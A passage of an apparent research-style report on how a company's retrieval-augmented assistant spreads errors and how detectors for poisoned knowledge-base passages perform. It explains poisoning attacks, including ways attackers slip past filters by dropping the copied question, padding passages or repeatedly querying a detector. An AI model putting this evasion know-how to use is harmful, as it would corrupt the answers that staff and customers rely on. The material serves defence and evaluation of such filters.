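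Connected web pages can bring other people's errors into a knowledge base. If a publisher changes one of the payment-rule pages that Brackwell has connected, the new text enters the knowledge base without anyone at Brackwell reading it. AI also writes a growing share of web text, though that text is not necessarily false. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, cite an estimate that AI generates half of newly published articles.

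For *A Research Agenda for Generative AI in Organizational Knowledge Management*, Schaetzle, Zöll and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 professionals from knowledge management, AI and IT consulting about the risks in storing, retrieving and transferring knowledge. The answers fell into eleven categories, including knowledge loss, system complexity and erroneous outputs, and some of the risks exist without generative AI. Interviews are good at finding problems that a benchmark would leave out, such as knowledge that disappears when an experienced employee retires. These interviews can't show how common a problem is, because 18 people are too few and consultants mostly see companies that have asked for help. They are also unlikely to reveal errors that nobody noticed.

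### One error, saved and cited again

Suppose Brackwell's 2021 procedure let buyers confirm new bank details by email, and the assistant once gives a buyer that procedure instead of the current rule. The buyer pastes the answer into a checklist for new staff and saves it to the shared drive. The next ingestion run indexes the checklist, which ranks high because it repeats the wording of the question. A colleague asks the same question, gets the same wrong answer with a citation to the checklist, and mentions it in a meeting. The transcription program then adds the meeting notes to the drive.

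| Stage | Three passages retrieved, with cosine | Passages that allow email |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first answer | 2021 procedure (0.95), current procedure (0.89), supplier's email (0.73) | 1 of 3 |
| After the checklist is on the drive | Checklist (0.96), 2021 procedure (0.95), current procedure (0.89) | 2 of 3 |
| After the meeting notes join it | Checklist (0.96), 2021 procedure (0.95), meeting notes (0.92) | 3 of 3 |
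| After someone deletes the 2021 procedure | Checklist (0.96), meeting notes (0.92), current procedure (0.89) | 2 of 3 |

By the third stage, the current procedure no longer reaches the reranker or the language model. Deleting the 2021 procedure brings the current one back, but the copies still outnumber it. The checklist also looks more trustworthy than the file it came from because it has a colleague's name and a recent date.

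Machine-written text may be especially likely to crowd out other documents. When Sun and colleagues had a model write 100 documents from only a company overview, a second model judged more than 40% of them very similar to another in the set. Several AI summaries of one subject could therefore fill most of the top $k$ results with the same version of the facts.

This loop could stop at several points. The model could use the current procedure, or the buyer could open the source before saving the answer. The studies below test these steps separately, but none follows an error through a whole company.

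### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that retrievers often rank a passage written by a language model above a human-written passage with the same meaning. If all retrievers did this, AI answers saved as documents would outrank the documents they came from, which would speed up the loop in which AI answers feed into later ones. Researchers have attributed this "source bias" to the similar design of retrievers and language models, or to retrievers' tendency to rank predictable wording higher.

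Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine-written versions. They measured the share of the top five places held by human text, giving higher places more weight, and subtracted the share held by machine text. A score of −1 means that only machine text appears, and +1 that only human text does. On MS MARCO, the scores were:

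| Type of retriever | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Trained on questions paired with relevant passages (5 models) | −0.121 to −0.020 |
| General-purpose embedding models (5 models) | −0.074 to +0.084 |
| Trained without relevance labels (3 models) | +0.094 to +0.384 |
| The same three after training on MS MARCO's relevance labels | −0.053 to +0.012 |

The five retrievers in the first row favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, though sometimes only slightly. The general-purpose models varied, and one of them, BCE, mostly favoured human text. Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. Passages labelled relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly rarer words than the rest, so a retriever learns to treat these qualities as signs of relevance. Machine-written text tends to have the same qualities. Balancing them in the training examples reduced the bias, and so did removing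 the corresponding component from the embeddings.

The original finding therefore holds for one kind of retriever but not for all. A company can test its own embedding model by indexing a few human documents alongside AI rewrites of them and checking which rank higher.

### What a model does when its documents disagree

A conflict can arise between a document and what the model learned in training. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 facts that had been reversed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One was the legal doctrine of *Chevron*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2024. They gave models a genuine but outdated document and measured how often it spoiled an answer that the model had got right without help:

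$$P=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\mathbb{I}\big(\hat{y}(q_i,d_i)\neq y_i^{*}\big)$$

Here $E$ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with no document, $d_i$ is the outdated document, $\hat{y}$ is the model's new answer and $y_i^{*}$ is the current correct one. With no instruction to trust the document, $P$ was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. Telling the models to follow the document when it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised $P$ to 66% and 75%. Many company assistants probably have a similar instruction, because their owners want answers from the documents and not from the model's memory.

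More knowledgeable models were also vulnerable. When given a single outdated document, GPT-5.5 got 74 of the 83 medical questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so the weakness is in telling outdated documents from current ones. These tests gave the model only an outdated document, whereas Brackwell's retriever would often return the current one too.

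When documents conflict, the source of a claim and how often it is repeated can affect which version the model adopts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory facts about invented people, places and products, so that the models could not rely on facts learned in training. The researchers compared the probability of each answer with and without source labels. Models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. In the loop above, the model could therefore adopt a mistake repeated in a checklist and meeting notes instead of the procedure marked as coming from the finance department.

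The models usually picked a version even when the documents gave no good reason to prefer either. When "Can't be answered" was an option, the average probability a model assigned to it ranged from 0.2% for two OLMo models to 59% for one Qwen model, and was well under half for most models. Schuster and colleagues retrained models to reduce the influence of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. That would help with copied errors, but repetition is sometimes good evidence, for example when two departments have separately confirmed a figure.

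In an older experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) paired web passages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and counted how often a model sided with each. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made a passage substantially more convincing. Scientific references and a confident tone had little effect or made it less convincing. This fits the checklist, which repeats the buyer's question and has no references.

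These results seem to conflict with the preference for government sources, but the experiments changed different things. Wan and colleagues altered the writing and left out the web address and publication date, while Schuster and colleagues attached a named source to otherwise identical tables. Wan and colleagues also used models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so their results may not hold for current models.

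### Will a human check?

Companies often answer worries about wrong AI output by saying a human will check it. This protects Brackwell only if the reader opens the source, the source is a real check on the answer, and the reader recognises the error and overrules the assistant.

**Readers rarely open sources.** In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, but participants hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) describes a larger panel of Google users, who clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview. Neither group was deciding whether to pay an invoice,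 and a buyer spending a company's money may be more careful.

**A citation is weak evidence that an answer is right.** *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of two commercial systems. Excluding questions that the documents were designed not to answer, one system gave 64 wrong answers, 98% of them with citations or other retrieved evidence, and the other gave 70, all with such evidence. The sources were usually on the right subject but did not settle the question. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that people nevertheless judge cited statements to be more accurate, in an experiment where all the statements were correct. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. In Brackwell's loop, a buyer who opens the citation would find the checklist, which is a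 copy of the assistant's answer.

**Careful readers still miss errors.** In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. To help them judge, each participant had either the full article, the three most relevant passages, or another AI's explanation of the answer. The error rates below are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

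| Help given | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 60% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, at 81% to 86%, but this measure does not show the difference that matters most for safety. The conditions were also favourable, since the participants knew that checking was their task and the researchers excluded people who did not open the material. But the participants were not experts and had little reason to care about threatened animals in Scotland.

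Professional training only partly protects people from AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. None of these professionals was reading an answer that cited company documents. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that few studies directly examine advisors provided by an organisation, and that most related studies record whether people followed an answer but not whether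 they doubted or checked it.

**People often give up a correct judgement when an AI disagrees.** *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, according to PsyPost, people without the assistant answered about 46% correctly, compared with 71% when the assistant was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time, and using the assistant made people more confident even when it led them into errors.

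Paying people to be accurate reduces the harm from wrong AI answers but doesn't eliminate it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. Participants with the model got 9% of answers right and said "I don't know" 3% of the time, compared with 27% and 44% for people without it. When paid for accuracy, the model's users got 16% right and said "I don't know" 8% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) puts more weight on incentives, because participants in Shaw and Nave's work who had both incentives and immediate feedback overruled wrong advice far more often, though it still lowered their accuracy.

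People seem to need feedback to learn which assistant to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, so people did not detect the bad assistant. Brackwell's buyer may get feedback weeks later, when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

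A second reader adds less protection than it seems to, because two people who read the same assistant's answer tend to make the same mistake. If each missed 26% of errors independently, only about 7% would get past both. The approval in finance therefore works better if the second person phones the number in the supplier record without consulting the assistant.

### Owners and expiry dates

A document's owner is a named person who has to keep it correct or withdraw it. None of these studies tests ownership itself, but an expiry date has to come from someone who knows when the rule changed.

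Ahmed and colleagues provide good evidence for stating in a document when it stops applying. They showed models the same old document with 50 questions, once while it was still valid and once afterwards. Dates alone changed the answers only a little. When the text also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the large Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. At Brackwell, the line "Replaced by section 7 on 1 March 2024" would therefore help more than the year 2021 in a file name, provided the line stays with each passage when the software splits the document.

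Software can also filter facts by validity before the model reads anything. *NuggetIndex* (2026) stores single facts with the period in which each one holds and a status such as active or disputed. This raised the share of retrieved facts that were valid at the time of the question by 9.1 percentage points, to 93.1%, and cut the share of answers with contradictory facts from 16.1% to 7.2%. Favouring newer documents helped less. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, it reduced stale answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could move the outdated document up the ranking. In Brackwell's loop, a preference for newer files would favour the checklist.

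### Labels for machine-written text

A label would let the software keep AI answers out of the index or rank them below their source documents. The evidence for this is indirect, because Schuster and colleagues showed that models take a named source into account but did not test the label "written by AI". Repetition could also outweigh the label. The Melbourne survey suggests that companies cannot rely on staff to add labels. Brackwell could have the assistant add a label and source links to every exported answer, although pasting the text into a new file would lose both.

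The safest rule is probably that an AI answer may not serve as evidence for another answer until a named person has compared it with the original document. The assistant can still find the earlier answer, but it has to cite the original document. This would have stopped the checklist from counting as a second source for the 2021 rule.

### Showing conflicts instead of one answer

Ordinary RAG systems place contradictory passages side by side in the prompt and may not mention the contradiction in their answers. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of vitamin D guidelines that recommended 400 units in 2010 and 600 to 800 in 2020, and proposes detecting and classifying the conflict before the model writes its answer. A simpler option is a prompt, such as one in *ConflictScore* (2026), that tells the model to attribute claims to particular documents and acknowledge conflicting views.

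Blanchard and colleagues found that noticeable inconsistencies and source citations reduce people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. Such warnings also may not protect an organisation legally. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

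Showing every conflict would give readers too many old versions to sort through. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) notes that earlier work had treated outdated facts, disputed opinions, ambiguous questions and plain contradictions separately, and proposes a classification that covers them all. If Brackwell knows that section 7 replaced the 2021 procedure, the assistant should give the current rule and perhaps mention that it changed. If two current documents conflict, it should show both and name the owner who can resolve the conflict.

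### Using human attention where it helps

Irons and colleagues found in an experiment that people check an AI's answers better when the software shows them source passages instead of the AI's argument for its answer. When the answer summarises a long document, showing the full text may work even better.

Software can also pick out the answers most worth checking. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found five wrong. Claims that a second automatic judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. With only five errors, the 27.3% figure is very uncertain, but the gap is large enough that it makes sense to review claims when the judges disagree. One error put a heart-rate threshold at 175 beats per minute instead of 170, which a tired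 reader could easily miss.

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the answers they check. *DeepFact* (2026) tested PhD-level specialists in a similar way. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers. Brackwell could add a few wrong answers about invented suppliers to its monthly reviews and afterwards tell the reviewers which ones they missed. This would also give them the feedback that the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed.

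## Detecting poisoned content

Staff can check only a small share of what an assistant reads, so researchers have built software that looks for poisoned passages. Most of these detectors run between retrieval and the language model. They give each retrieved passage a suspicion score and drop any that score above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages that get through.

### Unusual wording and excessive similarity

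A perplexity filter has a small language model, often GPT-2, read a passage and records how well the model could predict each word from the words before it:

$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i}\log p(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th word of passage $R$, and the perplexity is $e^{f(R)}$. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The nonsense strings that some white-box attacks produce might reach several thousand. The filter relies on poisoned text being less fluent than legitimate text, but in most recent attacks a language model writes the poison, and it reads smoothly. This is why perplexity filtering barely affected the attacks in the RAG Security Bench.

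Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, try to make better use of this signal with a filter called RAGuard. It retrieves 15 passages instead of five, to bring in more honest ones, and splits each passage in half. It drops a passage if the two halves differ unusually in perplexity, if either half has unusually high perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. The best five of the remaining passages go to the model. RAGuard sets the cutoffs for these tests using 1,000 passages sampled from the knowledge base. The test for a difference between the halves excludes the most extreme 2.5% at each end of the range, and the other two tests each exclude the top 2.5%, so together they could drop up to 10% of honest passages.

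Attackers need their planted text to be retrieved, so it tends to match the question more closely than honest text does. The similarity test relies on this difference, but a helpful page at Brackwell headed "How do I change a supplier's bank details?" would match just as closely.

In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) detect poisoned passages by counting words instead of comparing embeddings. A small language model drafts an answer from each passage. Their filter then counts how often words from the question and the draft answer appear in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in it. A 30-word planted passage that repeats the question and states the false answer scores high, while a manual page that covers several subjects scores lower. The filter removes passages that score above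 a threshold, which is hard to set because a high one lets poisoned passages through and a low one removes legitimate text. They therefore also trained a classifier that combines this score with perplexity and two other features.

### Clusters and contradictions

An attacker who plants five passages for one question usually has one model write all five, so they resemble each other. *TrustRAG* (2025) therefore splits the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and drops a group whose members are suspiciously alike. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies the same idea to the whole knowledge base, excluding documents that lie very close to the centre of a cluster.

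Sun and colleagues found that legitimate company documents also resemble each other. If Brackwell repeated the bank-details rule in its manual, training slides and newsletter, the three passages might look like a coordinated attack. A single planted document forms no cluster, so a search for clusters would miss it.

Other detectors look for contradictions. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. A filter called ReliabilityRAG compares the retrieved passages in this way and keeps the largest set in which no two contradict each other. This works if most of the passages are genuine. If three planted passages agree that buyers may phone the number in the request, and only section 7 of the manual contradicts them, the filter would drop section 7, which contains the correct rule.

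Test results fit this explanation. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, using ten retrieved passages. With three planted passages per question, the filter cut the attack success rate from 32% to 16%. With five, it raised the rate from 30% to 46%.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) found that an NLI check alone raised no false alarms but caught too few poisoned passages to serve as a detector. Some got through whatever the thresholds, because recognising them requires outside knowledge of the facts. The test used only 15 poisoned samples per run, which weakens the evidence that the check avoids false alarms.

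### The model's internal activations

A detector can also examine the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes in each layer as it processes text. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) records every layer's activations for the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. It trains a second network on correct answers from accurate passages and attacker-chosen answers from poisoned ones. To judge a new answer, it finds the most similar of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

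RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers across three datasets and five models. It still worked when only one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, which leaves a cluster filter little to detect. The check takes about two milliseconds per answer.

However, RevPRAG needs the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an outside service can't use it. It also flags answers without identifying the passage responsible. Its training and test examples came from the same collection, so it might do worse against a style of attack missing from that collection. The training data also contained no honest mistakes, so the tests don't show whether RevPRAG would flag an answer based on Brackwell's 2021 procedure.

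### Reported results

These figures are for PoisonedRAG attacks on Natural Questions:

| Detector | Measured by | Poison missed | Honest items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Cheng and colleagues | 40.7% | 69.7% |
| RAGuard | Cheng and colleagues | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| TrustRAG | Cheng and colleagues | 5.9% | 55.2% |
| RevPRAG (judges answers, with Llama-3-8B) | Tan and colleagues | 1.4% | 0.9% |

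The perplexity filter flagged a larger share of clean passages than of poisoned ones, so reversing its labels would have worked slightly better. TrustRAG caught nearly all the poisoned passages but also dropped more than half of the clean ones. Even without an attack, it dropped 20.5% of clean passages on Natural Questions and 47.2% on MS-MARCO. Cheng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the RAG Security Bench also found that TrustRAG discards clean passages.

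### Ranking well and deciding badly

Researchers often summarise a detector with the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the tabular experiments. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s_{\text{poisoned}} > s_{\text{honest}}\big)$$

Suppose a detector gives five honest passages scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.30, and two poisoned ones 0.25 and 0.40. The poisoned passage scores higher in nine of the ten possible pairs of a poisoned and an honest passage, so the AUROC is 0.9. If the detector drops everything above 0.5, it catches neither poisoned passage. If it drops everything above 0.2, it catches both but also drops one honest passage. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. A deployed filter has to use one threshold, usually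 chosen before anyone has seen a real attack.

### The question inside the poison

Kumar and Sahaym (2026) argue in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that published detection results may depend more on how researchers wrote the poisoned passages than on how well detectors recognise them. Every passage that PoisonedRAG plants begins with the target question, so a detector can succeed just by looking for that question.

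Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used poison that contained the target question. In five others, the poison stood out by its length or by repeated text. In one of those five, word count alone separated poison from clean passages with an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used poison without any of these cues, and the other six did not publish enough detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the setting they used.

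To measure the effect, Kumar and Sahaym ran each detector twice on the Natural Questions passages released with PoisonedRAG, changing only whether the planted passages began with the target question. They also built a crude reference detector that mainly checks whether a passage contains the question word for word.

| Detector | Poison missed, question included | Poison missed, question removed | Honest passages flagged, question included | Honest passages flagged, question removed |
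|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (GPT-2) | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, cluster stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG, contradiction check | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| Search for the copied question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

RAGuard's ranking and decisions both got worse when the question was removed, with its AUROC falling from 0.953 to 0.758. With the question included, the crude text search outperformed every published detector in the table. Removing the question weakened the attack only slightly, because the retriever still found 93% of the planted passages. The knowledge base had only 24,295 documents, and removing the question would probably weaken the attack more in one with millions.

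TrustRAG held up because it looks for passages that resemble each other, and the five planted passages were still alike without the question. But Kumar and Sahaym regard this similarity as another artefact of how PoisonedRAG builds its poison. They also ran TrustRAG's released code on the five passages that its own retriever ranked highest. When the planted passages included the question, all five retrieved passages were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned no passages for 84. Detection was nearly perfect when measured by the poison removed, but the assistant had nothing left to answer those 84 questions from.

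Passage length can also reveal poisoned content. In a medical knowledge base, the planted passages were so much shorter than the legitimate ones that a detector that only counted words had an AUROC of 1.000. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned passages to normal length with legitimate sentences whose words they had shuffled, TrustRAG's miss rate rose from 0% to 82.7%.

Kumar and Sahaym also trained their own detector. When the poisoned passages were padded, it still ranked passages well, with an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its normal threshold. It had learned to treat short passages as poison, so it gave the padded ones low scores. Most of these scores were still higher than those of honest passages, and lowering the threshold until it flagged 5% of honest passages would have cut the miss rate to 32.1%.

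Kumar and Sahaym call this calibration collapse, and a new threshold can partly repair it. In signal collapse, the detector ranks passages no better than chance, so no threshold can help. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the question and the difference in length from the medical poison, their detector's AUROC fell to 0.503, but only 18% of the planted passages then reached the search results. A more capable attacker, who could query the detector up to 500 times per document, got 97.7% of the poison past it.

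#### Limits of the critique

Of the many limits Kumar and Sahaym list, the most important for readers comparing products is that they rewrote most of the detectors from published descriptions. They also tested the original software for TrustRAG and one other filter, but not for the rest. Their version of RAGuard missed 19.1% of the poison even with the question included, against 3.8% in Cheng and colleagues' own test. The rewritten software or the different test conditions may explain part of that gap, but neither explains the jump to 76.3%, since the 19.1% and 76.3% runs used the same software.

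The tests were also small. Each result came from 40 questions and one retriever, with no reranker. The knowledge bases held 21,000 to 34,000 documents, while researchers commonly use millions. Some thresholds were based on 200 or fewer unpoisoned documents. For three of the four knowledge bases, Kumar and Sahaym generated the poison from templates, which probably made it easier to detect. How often the poison contains the question and how its length compares with that of unpoisoned text together predicted which knowledge bases would produce near-perfect results. For individual detectors, the predicted direction was wrong in 40 of 90 cases.

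They also withdrew two earlier findings. One was that padding defeats the perplexity filter. When they repeated the test with shuffled words as padding, the filter caught everything, so the original padding had worked only because it read smoothly. The other was a very high false-positive rate for one detector, which came from a mistake in their software. None of the tests measured whether a detector can tell poison from a genuine correction, which is the hardest case for a company that updates its rules.

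### Ten poisoned passages in 10,000

Laboratory tests use a much higher share of poisoned passages than a company is likely to encounter. Suppose Brackwell's retriever returns 10,000 passages in a month, of which 10 are poisoned. A filter that catches 80% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would flag 8 poisoned passages and about 500 honest ones.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

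$$\frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + w\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of passages that are poisoned, $c$ is the share of poison caught and $w$ is the false-positive rate. The same filter gives very different results as $\pi$ changes:

| Poisoned passages in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, as in a typical laboratory test | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
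| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The middle row matches the 1% of real résumés in which Duke University found hidden instructions, so it may suit material whose writers have a strong motive to manipulate the system. For the purchasing manual, even the last row probably overstates the share of poisoned passages. With 10 poisoned passages, the filter would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,200 honest passages for half of its alarms to be real. No detector in the two results tables came close to that while also catching most of the poison.

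False alarms also reduce accuracy if the filter drops passages without human review. If each of five retrieved passages has a 5% chance of being dropped by mistake, about 23% of questions lose at least one legitimate passage. If Brackwell records a rule in only one place, the dropped passage may be the only one with the answer.

### Newer filters

Two filters from 2026 address some of these criticisms. GuardRAG, from Jiao and colleagues, retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-identical ones and sorts the rest into clusters. Passages count as similar if they are closer than a cut-off, which the filter sets afresh for each question from the gaps between neighbouring passages. It then scores each cluster $C$ of at least three passages:

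$$S(C) = \cos(q,\mu_C)\cdot\log(|C|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_C+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the centre of the cluster, $\sigma_C$ is the average distance of its members from the centre, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Large, tight clusters close to the question score high, and GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring cluster.

Jiao and colleagues planted five passages per question and tested six answering models, including GPT-5. With GuardRAG, the average attack success rate was 0.8% on Natural Questions, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS MARCO, but the filter also removed 6%, 3% and 10% of the honest passages. When the attacker knew how the filter worked and selected passages that were less alike, GuardRAG reduced the success rate from 77% to 23%, which is still far above the averages above.

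Honest passages that paraphrase one another caused more trouble. When the researchers added such paraphrases and no poison, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest passages, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on the original passages. GuardRAG also ignores clusters of one or two passages, so it would not stop a single planted memo. Removing near-identical passages is risky too, because GuardRAG keeps whichever copy ranks higher. If a thief planted a copy of the current procedure with one digit of a phone number changed, and it ranked just above the original, the filter would drop the original.

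*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto et al., 2026) combines three checks on the top 50 passages. A clustering check groups the passages using a different embedding model from the retriever's and keeps the largest group. An overlap check drops any passage whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question. A consistency check gets a language model's own answer to the question and drops passages that clearly contradict that answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update.

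With its default setting, TRIS cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The overlap check alone cut the Natural Questions rate to 4%, so most of the gain came from spotting the copied question. Munir and colleagues then had the attacker paraphrase the question, which barely affected retrieval. The attack's success rate was 32% against the clustering and overlap checks. Adding the consistency check to every query lowered this to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

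The consistency check depends on what the language model already knows. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time and wrongly dropped none of 50 honest documents. It would presumably also abstain on Brackwell's internal rules, so it would neither do harm nor offer protection there. Munir and colleagues also found that a well-configured TrustRAG did about as well as TRIS against paraphrased poison, in a test of only 30 questions. They leave false-positive rates in real deployments to future work.

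A different system, also called *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), has the model answer once with all five passages, then again with each passage removed in turn. It drops the passage whose removal changes the answer most, giving extra weight if the model also becomes more certain. This cut attack success to zero in every completed test on Natural Questions, but the researchers wrote the poisoned passages themselves and did not test PoisonedRAG. The method needs six answers per question. At Brackwell, it could also drop the only passage that contains the right rule, because removing that passage may change the answer most.

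### Combining checks

Suppose three filters each catch 80% of the poison and wrongly flag 5% of honest passages. If their mistakes are independent, the way in which a company combines them makes a large difference:

| Rule | Poison caught | Honest passages flagged | Alarms in 10,000 passages, 10 of them poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 80% | 5% | 508, of which 8 are real |
| Drop if any of three flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% | about 1,435, of which 10 are real |
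| Drop if at least two of three flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% | about 81, of which 9 are real |

Requiring two filters to agree looks best by a wide margin, but only if their mistakes are independent. Three filters that all depend on the copied question would fail together if an attacker left it out. Cheng and colleagues make a similar assumption when they multiply the miss rates of RAGuard's three tests to get their mathematical guarantee. TRIS shows that adding checks can also make a filter worse. Running all three of its checks on every question let 9% of ordinary PoisonedRAG attacks through, compared with 3% for the clustering and overlap checks alone, because the consistency check also dropped legitimate passages.

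### Sending alarms to people

A filter that is too unreliable to delete passages may still be useful for deciding which ones a person should read. Kumar and Sahaym describe a gate with three outcomes, in which software passes a document, blocks it or sends it to a reviewer. Without the reviewer, the best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a poisoned passage than to block an honest one. If a miss costs $\rho$ times as much, the software should block every passage whose probability of being poisoned is at least

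$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

For the holiday policy, Brackwell might treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5. For bank details, a miss might be 20 times worse than a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 0.05. Reviewing passages also takes time, so the reviewer should get only the uncertain cases.

The rule needs true probabilities, and a detector's scores are often misleading outside the laboratory. Kumar and Sahaym trained their detector on search results in which 34.3% of the passages were poisoned. If only 0.1% are poisoned at Brackwell, and the evidence in the text is equally strong, a score that meant a 90% chance of poisoning in the laboratory means a chance of about 1.7%. A passage with that score would usually not be poisoned, so a person should check it before the software deletes it.

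Reviewing the 508 alarms may also take less work than it seems, because the retriever returns the same passages repeatedly and a reviewer needs to judge each one only once until somebody changes it. Brackwell could also limit reviews to passages that affect payments and safety. A reviewer who knows the purchasing rules can spot a false phone number in a well-written passage, which perplexity and clustering can't do.

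### What a fair test must report

Kumar and Sahaym propose six reporting rules for detectors:

- Say how often the poison contains the target question, and how its length compares with that of honest documents. The figures should describe the passages that the attack actually inserts.
- Remove at least two such cues, one at a time, and report the results even when nothing changes. If a test pads the poison, it should also try meaningless padding.
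- Give the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold a company would use, as well as the AUROC. If the detector outputs probabilities, report how far off they are at the share of poison in the test.
- State how many different scores the detector produces. If nearly all are close to 0 or 1, every threshold gives the same decisions, and the test says nothing about the choice of threshold.
- Compare detectors at the same false-positive rate. A filter that misses nothing but drops more than half of the honest passages is blocking the knowledge base, not detecting poison.
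- When an attack gets past the detector, check that the retriever still finds the planted text and that it still contains the false claim.

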